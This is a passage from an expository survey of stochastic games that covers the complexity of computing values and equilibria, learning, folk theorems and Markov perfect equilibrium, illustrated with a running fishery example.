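steps on an input of length $L$. This is quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent of $L$ grows slowly with $L$ instead of staying fixed. Leaving out constants, an input of 1,000 digits would take about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^9$ for a cubic algorithm and $10^{301}$ for one that takes $2^L$. By Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence, discounted games with $\gamma$ in the input also have a quasipolynomial algorithm.

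On 28 November, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had already solved the case of a fixed discount factor, so the new result presumably covers games where $\gamma$ is part of the input, or the equivalent undiscounted games.

Lu and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number of random positions, where chance alone chooses the next state. The turn-based fishery needs only one such position, because overfishing in H and restraint in D both lead to the same coin toss between H and D. When there are no random positions, the algorithm keeps one strategy for each player. Player 1's strategy guarantees a lower bound on the value of each state and player 2's an upper bound. Each round of improvements at least halves the largest gap between these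 bounds. The method draws on a construction from OpenAI's linear programming paper.

The algorithm replaces a random position with a final payoff of unknown size $x$ and runs the simpler algorithm with $x$ as a symbol. Whenever the next step depends on whether $x$ is above or below some number, a separate run of the simpler algorithm settles the comparison. Each random position therefore roughly squares the running time. With $k$ random positions, a game of size $N$ takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, whatever the payoffs, probabilities and discount factor. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but with ten random positions the exponent is around a thousand.

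### Zero-sum games with simultaneous moves

When players move at the same time, the value can be irrational, so an algorithm cannot always output it as a fraction. Deciding whether the value is at least a given rational number is no easier than deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given number. Hansen and Nie credit this result to Etessami and Yannakakis.

A variant of Renault's two-by-two game shows the connection. Suppose that after top and left, play continues only with probability $q$ and otherwise ends with a payoff of 0 for ever. The normalised value becomes

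$$v = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma q}}.$$

With $\gamma = \tfrac34$, this is $2 - \sqrt2$ for $q = \tfrac23$ and $4 - 2\sqrt3$ for $q = \tfrac13$. Now add a starting state that pays nothing and leads to the first game with probability $\tfrac23$ and to the second with probability $\tfrac13$. Its value is

$$\tfrac34\Big[\tfrac23\,(2-\sqrt2) + \tfrac13\,(4-2\sqrt3)\Big] = 2 - \tfrac12\big(\sqrt2 + \sqrt3\big).$$

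The value is therefore at least $\alpha$ exactly when $\sqrt2 + \sqrt3 \le 4 - 2\alpha$. Adding more games of this kind puts more square roots into the sum.

A computer can easily compare the sum of two square roots with a threshold. With many roots, the sum may agree with the threshold for a very long run of digits, and nobody has proved that checking polynomially many digits is always enough. It has long been an open question whether the problem is even in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

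Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that the exact problem is in FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. Solving Shapley's equation is an example, since its solution is a fixed point of such a function.

For long-run average payoffs, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, proved that comparing the value with a threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, so doing the arithmetic directly is impractical. They also proved that the comparison is no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The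 same upper bound holds for the opposite question, whether the value is below the threshold.

#### Approximating the value

Approximation avoids these comparisons, and for a fixed discount factor, value iteration does it in polynomial time. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, the method of Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, is much faster in the worst case. It works for any contraction that measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, as the Shapley operator does. With $d$ states and normalised values between 0 and 1, it finds every state's value to within $\varepsilon$ in

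$$\Big(\log \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(\log^2 d)}$$

arithmetic operations and evaluations of the operator. Each evaluation solves one matrix game per state by linear programming. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ now appears only inside a logarithm.

The algorithm starts with a cube that contains all possible lists of values, with one dimension for each state. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's side. At least one face is always safe to move, because the true value cannot be close to both. The side shrinks to $7/8$ of its length each round, so 52 rounds reduce it to a thousandth. For $\gamma = 0.999999$, value iteration would need about 6.9 million passes to guarantee the same accuracy.

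Each round takes far more computation than a pass of value iteration, however, because the algorithm must determine which face of the cube to move. It splits the states into two halves, fixes the values of one half at the centre of the cube and solves the smaller problem for the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats. The answers are reliable only if the true value lies extremely close to a face. By combining many such answers in a majority vote, a machine learning technique known as boosting, the algorithm gets one reliable enough to move the face by an eighth. It halves each smaller problem in the same way, which keeps the total computation quasipolynomial.

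Soleymani and Farina describe finding a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions of this kind as a central open problem. Such an algorithm would make it possible to approximate the values of simultaneous-move games in polynomial time when $\gamma$ is part of the input.

Asadi and Chatterjee cover discount factors even closer to 1, such as $1 - 2^{-2^n}$ in a game with $n$ states. For this factor, even the logarithm in Soleymani and Farina's bound is exponential in $n$. Such factors matter because discounted values may not get close to long-run average values until the discount factor is this close to 1. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time with a short certificate. A near-optimal strategy is not always short enough to be that certificate. If one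 player tries to reach a target state, near-optimal stationary strategies may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits. Membership in TFNP does not by itself give a fast way to find the approximation.

### General-sum games and PPAD

The standard complexity class for computing equilibria is PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. In End-of-Line, a short program describes an enormous network in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the network is finite and the given path never branches or merges, so it has to stop somewhere. But the path may have exponentially many points, and no known algorithm is efficient on every instance.

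Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in the class PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Markov games include one-shot games as a special case, so their stationary equilibria are at least as hard to find. In separate 2022 papers, Deng, Li and colleagues and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford showed that finding approximate stationary equilibria is also in PPAD, even when the game has many states.

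Turn-based games are hard too, although the one-shot problem in each state is just one player's choice of the best action. Jin and colleagues proved this for games with many players, and Daskalakis and colleagues proved it for two. In both cases, the discount factor is one half and the permitted error is a small constant that the proofs do not specify. Hansen and Nie gave a simpler proof with an explicit constant. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and totals are normalised, finding a stationary profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ is PPAD-hard for every

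$$\varepsilon < \frac{3-2\sqrt2}{288} \approx 0.0006.$$

Approximate equilibria are harder to find in two-player Markov games than in two-player one-shot games. For any fixed error, one can find an approximate equilibrium of a one-shot game in quasipolynomial time by searching through strategies that use only a few actions. If a quasipolynomial-time method existed for turn-based Markov games at an error of 0.0005, every problem in PPAD could be solved in quasipolynomial time.

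### How states act as circuit gates

The keep-or-send game illustrates the idea behind the hardness proofs. Let 1 stand for send and 0 for keep. Player 1's best reply is to send if player 2 keeps and to keep if player 2 sends, so state 1 works like a NOT gate whose input is player 2's action. Player 2's best reply is to do whatever player 1 does, so state 2 copies player 1's action. Connecting the two in a loop requires player 1's bit to equal its own opposite. No assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies this, so the equilibrium uses the intermediate values $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac5{12}$.

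Larger games can represent larger circuits. A state represents a gate, and the probability of one action in that state encodes the gate's output. Payoffs and transitions make the correct output the best reply to the gate's inputs. An equilibrium then gives every gate an output consistent with its inputs, even if the circuit has loops.

Hansen and Nie start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits of this kind. Each value can be 0, 1 or undecided, and a special gate takes one input and produces two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1. Without this gate, one could solve the problem by leaving every value undecided.

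Earlier proofs used circuits whose gates do approximate arithmetic, which needed more complicated arrangements of states. Building them separately for each gate led to a game with many players. Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the number to two by transforming the circuit so that they could colour its gates suitably. Pure-Circuit is simpler to use because it stays hard when the values are split into two groups so that each gate's inputs are in a different group from its outputs. Each player controls one group, so no player sets both a gate's input and its output.

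### Why two players are easier than three

Hansen and Nie also proved that computing an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD. PPAD problems correspond to fixed points of functions that use only addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. This makes the result difficult to prove, because a player's value in a state the other player controls is a sum of probabilities times action values, and both are unknown.

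They avoid the product by first leaving out the probabilities. In equilibrium, the player who controls a state uses only actions that are best for that player, so the other player's value at that state must lie between the smallest and largest values those actions give the other player. A function without products can express this condition. Once the values are known, the mixture can be found from where the other player's value lies in this range, as with player 1's mixture in the keep-or-send game. Zinkevich and colleagues had suggested combining state values with action values in this way. When the data are rational, a function without products always has a rational fixed point, so every two-player turn-based game with rational data has a rational stationary equilibrium.

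With a third player, one mixture has to produce the right values for two other players at once. Suppose player 1 is indifferent between two actions. Let them give player 2 values of $a$ and $b$, and player 3 values of $c$ and $d$. If the other players' values in the state are $V_2$ and $V_3$, they must lie the same share of the way along their ranges:

$$\frac{V_2 - a}{b - a} = \frac{V_3 - c}{d - c}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (V_2 - a)(d - c) = (V_3 - c)(b - a).$$

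All six quantities can be unknown, so the equations again contain products of unknowns. Such equations can have irrational solutions, and Hansen and Nie constructed three-player turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. Finding exact equilibria of such games cannot be a PPAD problem, because PPAD problems have solutions that can be written in finitely many digits. Hansen and Nie then used these games to build four-player games in which computing an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. Finding approximate equilibria remains in PPAD for any number of players.

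### Coarse correlated equilibria

In a one-shot game, players can avoid this difficulty by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $z$ over joint actions from which no player gains by refusing in advance to take part and choosing an action alone. For every player $i$ and action $b$, it must satisfy

$$\sum_a z(a)\, r_i(a) \ge \sum_a z(a)\, r_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

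These inequalities are linear in $z$, so a linear program finds a solution. Players can also find one in a decentralised way if each uses a learning method that in the long run does as well as the best fixed action would have done. Their average play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In a Markov game, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium assigns a distribution over joint actions to each state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even approximate ones are PPAD-hard to find in two-player turn-based games, if no player may gain more than a small amount by deviating, whatever the starting state. Only one player chooses in each state of a turn-based game, so there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, and these equilibria are the same as stationary Nash equilibria.

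The problem becomes easy if strategies can vary with the round. For a fixed discount factor, players can cut the game off once the remaining rounds are negligible and work backwards from the last round. In each state and round, they already know what every possible next state is worth, so they only need to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game. For the fishery with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.1 from the cut-off, this means solving at most 134 small linear programs over 67 seasons. This method doesn't work for stationary strategies because there is no last round to start from.

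Working backwards also finds approximate Nash equilibria of turn-based games, because at each step only one player picks a best action. With simultaneous moves, each step would require computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard in general.

#### Equilibria from a given starting distribution

A weaker requirement is that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, on average over a given distribution of starting states. A profile can then be far from equilibrium in a few states that have little weight in the average, so some gates in the circuit construction may have the wrong output. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore needed a further assumption, the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, to prove that such stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find. The conjecture, as described in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*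 (2026), is that for some fixed tolerances, finding values that satisfy all but a small fraction of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. The original version also requires a quasilinear reduction, which lengthens the problem by at most logarithmic factors.

OpenAI has since proved the conjecture with a quasilinear reduction. The result appears as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's results as of 7 October. The hardness result for a given starting distribution therefore no longer depends on an unproved conjecture. Like every PPAD-hardness result, it does not rule out that all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

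### Learning the game while playing it

Working backwards requires players to know the payoffs and transition probabilities. If they don't, they have to explore, and may reach some states only rarely. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR, lets players learn an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose strategies vary with the round. It runs in polynomial time and needs polynomially many trial runs, a number that grows only linearly with the number of players. Earlier methods either needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of players or produced history-dependent strategies. With SPoCMAR, players can learn without a central coordinator, but they need access to the same random numbers.

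Yorulmaz and colleagues remove this shared source of randomness. Their players cannot communicate, and each learns only from private feedback. The resulting equilibrium consists of the strategies the players used during learning. To play it, one would pick a past repetition at random and have everyone use their strategy from it. No player can gain much by deviating, even to a strategy that depends on the whole history.

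For a fixed discount factor, this method takes quasipolynomial time to reach an error of $1/n^c$, where $n$ measures the size of the game and $c$ is any constant. This guarantee is more theoretical than practical. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and an error of 0.01, the truncated game has 12 rounds, and the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{24}$ repetitions, ignoring constants.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give evidence that independent learners cannot do this in polynomial time. A learner that stops after $T$ repetitions produces an equilibrium that mixes at most $T$ profiles, in each of which the players act independently. They call such an equilibrium sparse if $T$ is polynomial in the size of the game. Their result relies on an assumption they call "ETH for PPAD". Under it, for every fixed rational discount factor above 0 and every polynomial limit on $T$, there is an error of the form $1/n^c$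 at which no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse equilibrium.

This does not contradict the fast method of working backwards, because the equilibria it finds need not be sparse. Suppose two players toss a shared coin each season to decide whether both restrain or both overfish. Over 67 seasons there are $2^{67}$ possible sequences of tosses, each with its own pair of plans. The players can follow the coin without listing the sequences, but a mixture of past repetitions would need a separate profile for each one.

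#### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The manuscript and a computer-checkable version of the proof are public, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

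"ETH for PPAD" is the separate assumption that, if the program describing an End-of-Line network has length $n$, finding another end takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor that is a power of $\log n$. End-of-Line can be translated into 3-SAT problems of about the same length, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would refute both assumptions.

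The new algorithms are not that fast. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, explain that OpenAI's algorithm and another by Anthropic's Claude only lower the exponent by a power of $\log n$, which is consistent with "ETH for PPAD". Under the same assumption, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find approximate Nash equilibria of one-shot games at any fixed error below 1, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the number of players is a large enough constant. The lower bound for independent learners also holds for now, but a 3-SAT algorithm running in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ would refute the assumption behind both results.

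## What stationary strategies leave out

No player can gain by deviating from a stationary equilibrium, even with a strategy that uses the whole history. But a game may have other equilibria in which all the players use the history, and these can give everyone a higher payoff. This is possible in discounted general-sum games because players can reward and punish one another. In zero-sum games, memory helps only when there is no discounting, as in the Big Match.

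### Impatient players in the fishery

If $\gamma = 0.4$ in the fishery, overfishing in both states is the only stationary equilibrium. To prove this, let player 2 use any stationary strategy, let $V$ be player 1's values under a best reply to it, and let $\Delta = V(H) - V(D)$. In H, overfishing adds 1 to player 1's payoff and lowers the probability of a healthy stock next season by one half, so it is strictly better than restraint if $0.4 \times \tfrac12 \times \Delta < 1$, that is, if $\Delta < 5$. In D, overfishing adds 1 and lowers that probability by at most one half, so $\Delta < 5$ is enough there too.

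It remains to show that $\Delta$ is below 5. Player 1 can always overfish in D, which pays 1 and leaves the stock depleted, so

$$V(D) \ge 1 + 0.4\,V(D).$$

If player 2 restrains in H with probability $y$, then $V(H)$ equals one of the following, depending on whether player 1 restrains or overfishes there:

$$1 + 2y + 0.4\,V(D) + 0.2(1+y)\Delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2 + 2y + 0.4\,V(D) + 0.2\,y\,\Delta.$$

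If $\Delta$ is negative, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we subtract the inequality for $V(D)$ and use $y \le 1$. The first case gives $\Delta \le 2 + 0.4\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is at most 3.33. The second gives $\Delta \le 3 + 0.2\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is at most 3.75.

Overfishing in both states is therefore the only best reply to every stationary strategy. The same reasoning works for every discount factor below one half, and also if player 2's strategy depends on the round number, so using the round number does not help the players either. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the equilibrium is worth 2.67 to each player in H and 1.67 in D, although joint restraint would be worth 5 in H.

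Now let both players use a trigger strategy, which punishes any departure from agreed behaviour. They restrain until someone overfishes, and then overfish for ever. From H, a player who complies gets 3 every season, for a total of $3/0.6 = 5$. A player who overfishes gets 4 now. Next season the stock is equally likely to be healthy or depleted, and the other player will overfish from then on. The best reply to that is to overfish as well, so the total from deviating is

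$$4 + 0.4\big[\tfrac12 \times 2.67 + \tfrac12 \times 1.67\big] \approx 4.87.$$

Complying is better. The punishment is credible too, because both players are then following the stationary equilibrium, and neither can gain by leaving it.

Depletion alone would not deter overfishing. If both players restrained in H and overfished in D regardless of history, a player who overfished a healthy stock once would gain 1 and lose only $0.4 \times \tfrac12 \times 3.33 \approx 0.67$ on average. Under the trigger strategy, a deviator also loses when the stock survives, because a healthy stock is then worth 2.67 instead of 5. This adds $0.4 \times \tfrac12 \times 2.33 \approx 0.47$ to the expected loss, bringing it to 1.13, which exceeds the gain of 1.

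For a general discount factor, overfishing for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in D and $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$ in H. Complying is at least as good as deviating if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 4 + \frac{\gamma}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma^2 + 5\gamma - 2 \ge 0,$$

which means $\gamma \ge (\sqrt{33}-5)/2 \approx 0.372$. No harsher punishment could lower this threshold, since a player who always overfishes gets at least as much as the punishment gives, whatever the other player does. For discount factors from 0.372 up to one half, players can sustain joint restraint in H only by using the history.

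The players only need to remember whether anyone overfished last season. Starting from H, they could restrain in the first season, then keep restraining if the stock is healthy and nobody overfished the season before, and overfish otherwise. Punishment still lasts forever, because overfishing in one season triggers overfishing in the next.

At $\gamma = 0.4$, the players are too impatient for any threat of punishment to persuade them to wait for a recovery if the game starts in D. Joint restraint gives each player only 1.25, while a player who always overfishes is guaranteed 1.67.

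### The folk theorem

When players are very patient, letting strategies depend on past play adds a whole range of equilibrium payoffs. Game theorists call such results "folk theorems" and first proved them for repeated games. Dutta (1995) extended the result to Markov games with full observation in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*.

The theorem concerns normalised totals as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Let $F(s)$ be the limit of the set of payoff lists that the players could achieve from state $s$ by acting together, including averages of such lists. Let $m_i(s)$ be the limit of player $i$'s minmax payoff, which is the lowest level to which the others can hold player $i$ when player $i$ replies as well as possible. There are three conditions:

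- $F(s)$ is the same set $F$ for every starting state.
- For each player $i$, $m_i(s)$ is the same number $m_i$ for every starting state.
- The set $F^*$ of payoff lists in $F$ that give every player $i$ at least $m_i$ has a non-empty interior. With two players, this means that it has a positive area.

The set of equilibrium payoffs then converges to $F^*$ from every starting state. Here, the strategies in an equilibrium must form a Nash equilibrium after every history, so no punishment is an empty threat. The third condition makes it possible to reward the players who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender.

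Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for players who see the state and a public signal about the actions, but may not see the actions themselves. The signal and the next state together must give the players enough statistical evidence to detect a deviation and identify who deviated. Players always have this evidence under full observation.

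The fishery satisfies all three conditions. Together, the players can move the stock from either state to the other, so the starting state does not affect what very patient players can achieve. Each player's minmax payoff is 1 in the limit, because an opponent who always overfishes soon depletes the stock and keeps it depleted. $F^*$ is the four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.2, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2.2).

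The corner (2.2, 1) combines two ways of playing. Four fifths of the time, player 1 alone overfishes whenever the stock is healthy, and both restrain until it recovers, which gives long-run averages of 2 and 0.5. The rest of the time, both restrain in a healthy stock and get 3 each. Player 2 accepts this only because the alternative is permanent overfishing. The three pure stationary equilibria from the section on general-sum games approach only two points of $F^*$, (3, 3) and (1, 1).

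### Why changing states make cooperation harder to enforce

A repeated game has the same one-shot game in every round, whereas a deviation in a Markov game can change the state, and with it the payoffs and punishments that remain possible. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give an extreme case. Any one-shot game can be the first round of a Markov game that then enters an absorbing state. If nobody has a choice in that state, nobody can punish what happened in the first round, and patience makes no difference.

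The fishery would fail the first condition if a depleted stock could never recover. The players could still average 3 each starting from H, but neither could average more than 1 starting from D.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto avoid such cases by assuming that the game is irreducible, which means that no single player can permanently keep it out of any state. Irreducibility ensures that the limits of the feasible and minmax payoffs do not depend on the starting state, but it is not necessary for this. Either player in the fishery can prevent a recovery, yet the fishery satisfies Dutta's conditions. Whether a game is irreducible also depends on how the modeller describes the state. If the state includes last round's joint action, a player can avoid some states forever by never taking a certain action. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore recommend keeping the state space as small as possible.

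The proofs need changes too. In a repeated game, if an equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of the players' payoffs, the weighted sum of their future payoffs can't exceed that maximum, whatever happens in the current round. In a Markov game it can, because a move to a better state raises future payoffs even if nobody has earned a reward. Hörner and colleagues deal with this by adding up the changes over long blocks of rounds. Fudenberg and Yamamoto instead follow play until the state returns to its starting value. The players respond only to the state until it returns, and then they settle rewards and punishments.

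All these results assume that players are patient enough to care little about how long it takes to move between states. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, drop this assumption. They let players act more and more often while the rate at which the state changes stays fixed relative to the players' impatience. In the fishery, crews would decide every hour about a stock that changes over years. Time spent in a poor state then still lowers players' payoffs, however often they act, and the theorem requires a new definition of which payoffs are feasible and individually rational.

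### Markov perfect equilibrium

Many economists restrict their models to stationary equilibria even though they know others exist. The usual concept is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium after every history and depend only on the part of the past that matters for payoffs. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) applied it to two firms that take turns to act. Each firm responds only to the action its rival is currently committed to.

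In their later general treatment, Maskin and Tirole count two histories of the same length as equivalent if every player's payoffs after one are a positive multiple of those after the other, plus an amount that depends only on the other players' current actions. This requirement can be stricter than stationarity. In the variant of the fishery where both states have the same transition probabilities and every payoff in D is 4 less than in H, the payoffs in the two states differ only by a constant. A Markov strategy in Maskin and Tirole's sense must therefore treat the states alike, but a stationary strategy need not.

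Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction because it removes many equilibria, makes the state's effect on behaviour clearer, and leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data. They also defend it on principle, arguing that Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality and that players who use them treat situations with the same strategic structure alike, however they arose. In *Stationary Markov Equilibria*, Duffie, Geanakoplos and colleagues (1994) also suspect that other equilibria require "implausibly sophisticated coordination".

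Stationary strategies also require players to observe only the current state, but that state can be enormous, as in the traffic example. In *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011) doubt that players in large games are as rational as Markov perfect equilibrium requires. They study a simpler concept, in which each player assumes that the distribution of the others' states stays at its long-run average.

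#### Leaving out reward and punishment

In the fishery, stationary strategies stop deterring players who are too impatient. In other games, they fail at every discount factor. Hörner and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which player 1 acts only in state 1 and player 2 only in state 2. The active player can choose L, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or R, which gives the active player 0 and the other player 3. The state changes with probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R.

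If both players always choose R, each averages 1.5 in the long run. But L gives the active player a higher payoff now and a better chance of moving to the other state, where that player never gets less than 1. L is therefore the better choice against every stationary strategy, and the only stationary equilibrium gives each player 1, however patient they are. Players who use the history can get close to 1.5 each if they are patient enough. This works even if they see only the state, because a state that changes too quickly is evidence that someone has chosen L.

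One defence of the restriction is that such schemes may be fragile. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, consider a shop that faces a new potential competitor every period. Each competitor sees only the previous period before deciding whether to enter, and the shop then fights or accommodates anyone who does. Some equilibria deter entry, because competitors are more likely to enter after seeing the shop accommodate.

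Suppose, however, that each player's payoffs also vary slightly at random, and that only that player sees this variation. The shop is then almost never indifferent between fighting and accommodating. The next competitor will not see what happened before the current period, so the shop has no reason to let those earlier events affect its choice. The current competitor can foresee this, so it has no reason to respond to them either. Only the Markov equilibrium remains, in which every competitor enters and the shop always accommodates.

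Bhaskar and colleagues prove this for games in which one player moves at a time and all players, except possibly one, have limited memory. The argument does not extend to simultaneous moves, where two players can respond to the same past event only because each expects the other to. Under the one-season rule for the fishery at $\gamma = 0.4$, for example, each player overfishes after someone has overfished because the other will. Every action the rule prescribes is strictly better than the alternative, so small private changes in payoffs would not give either player a reason to deviate. Two crews that watch each other's boats could easily use this rule, but a model that allows only stationary strategies would wrongly predict overfishing.

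Maskin and Tirole also report a criticism by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who argued that stationarity simplifies players' behaviour but also makes their beliefs passive. Suppose a bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand half of the surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% for 17 rounds in a row. The other side must still expect a demand for half in the next round. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example describes uncertainty about the bargainer's preferences, which the model should include. Players would then revise their beliefs even if they used Markov strategies.

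#### What counts as the state

Whether restraint is a stationary equilibrium at $\gamma = 0.4$ depends on whether the modeller includes last season's joint action in the state. Maskin and Tirole's test excludes that joint action from the state.

But a tiny change in payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose overfishing two seasons in a row wears out the gear and lowers the player's payoff by 0.01. Last season's actions now affect payoffs, so the one-season rule is a Markov strategy, and joint restraint in H becomes a Markov perfect equilibrium outcome.

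Maskin and Tirole raise this problem and answer it with the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. A cost of 0.01 should not change behaviour much, so they would consider only equilibria of the altered game that are close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original. In the fishery, these are equilibria with overfishing. They prove that such a nearby equilibrium exists for almost all games. The principle gives a consistent way to choose between equilibria, but someone who thinks real crews would punish each other has no reason to accept it.

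#### Several equilibria remain

Restricting players to stationary strategies can still leave several predictions, as the fishery's three pure stationary equilibria at $\gamma = 0.9$ show. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) show that almost all Markov games with finitely many states and actions have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that each of these equilibria survives small private changes in payoffs. A finite list is far smaller than the continuous range of payoffs in the folk theorem, but players still need some way to settle on one equilibrium.

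### When no stationary equilibrium exists

If the state can be any number in an interval, such as the exact tonnage of fish, a game may have no stationary equilibrium. *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gives two examples with finitely many players and actions. In the first, only one player moves at a time and the transitions are deterministic. This game has no equilibrium in Markov strategies and not even an approximate one in stationary strategies. Rounding the state to a finite grid gives a game with a stationary equilibrium, but however fine the grid, some player could gain more than a fixed amount by deviating from those strategies in the original game.

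Levy's second example was meant to show that the problem remains even when transitions are random and all have densities relative to one fixed distribution. It used a one-shot game whose equilibria form a circle. Levy needed to pair each equilibrium with a slightly altered game whose own equilibria were all far from it. McLennan found that the pairing did not achieve this and proved that no pairing of the required kind could. In their 2015 correction, Levy and McLennan replaced the example with the eight-player game described earlier. That game does have approximate stationary equilibria because its transitions have densities.

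The usual existence proof fails because a sequence of stationary profiles may no longer have a stationary profile as its limit. Suppose two crews both show restraint when the stock, measured in whole kilograms, is even, and both overfish when it is odd. As the unit shrinks to grams, then milligrams, and so on, each crew's strategy near any given tonnage looks more and more like tossing a fair coin. But the crews always do the same thing, as if they shared one coin, and no pair of independent stationary strategies can describe this correlation in the limit.

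#### Public signals and one round of memory

Players can produce the missing correlation with a public signal in every round. Nowak and Raghavan proved in *Existence of Stationary Correlated Equilibria with Symmetric Information for Discounted Stochastic Games* (1992) that a stationary equilibrium with such signals exists under fairly general conditions, including compact action sets and payoffs and transition densities that vary continuously with the joint action. Because the signal can select among several equilibria of the one-shot game in each state, the set of possible expected payoffs is convex, as the fixed-point theorem requires.

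Duffie and colleagues proved a related result in which the public information includes the players' expected future payoffs. They made stronger assumptions about the transitions, including that all transition distributions give probability zero to the same sets of states. Under these assumptions, they found an equilibrium with stable long-run frequencies, which statisticians need to estimate such a model from data.

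Levy points out in *A Discounted Stochastic Game with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* that Levy's first example has no stationary correlated equilibrium either, so adding public signals does not give the game a stationary equilibrium. Nowak and Raghavan's theorem does not apply because the game's transitions have no densities.

*A note on semi-Markov perfect equilibria in discounted stochastic games* (Barelli and Duggan, 2014) replaces the signal with memory by letting each player's action depend on the current state and on the previous round's state and joint action. An equilibrium in such strategies exists if all transitions have densities relative to a fixed distribution that gives no single state positive probability.

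#### Noise in the state

The state may already contain something that works as a public signal. In *Noisy Stochastic Games* (Duggan, 2012), one component of the state is random noise. The previous state and actions do not affect the noise directly, and each single value of it has probability zero. Under these conditions, a stationary equilibrium exists. Unlike a coin toss, the noise may also affect payoffs and transitions. In the fishery, it could be the exact water temperature.

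He and Sun relax this condition in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*. Roughly, they require that the densities of the next state depend on only part of the information in that state, and that the rest still vary even once that part is known. Players can use this remaining variation to switch between one-shot equilibria, as they would with a public signal.

He and Sun also allow the densities to be finite sums of terms, each combining a part that depends on the past with a fixed distribution of shocks. This covers shocks whose distribution depends on the players' actions. In one example, two firms choose from a finite list of prices, and the distribution of next period's demand depends on those prices and on which firms were free to change them.

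Levy and McLennan's game does not meet He and Sun's condition. From state $s$, the game either ends or moves to a random point between $s$ and 1, so the density of the next state is zero below $s$ and positive above it. As $s$ varies, this cut-off separates every state from every other, which leaves no variation for the players to use as a signal. He and Sun show that their condition is as weak as possible for proofs that reduce the problem to a one-shot game in each state, so a more general existence theorem would need a different method.
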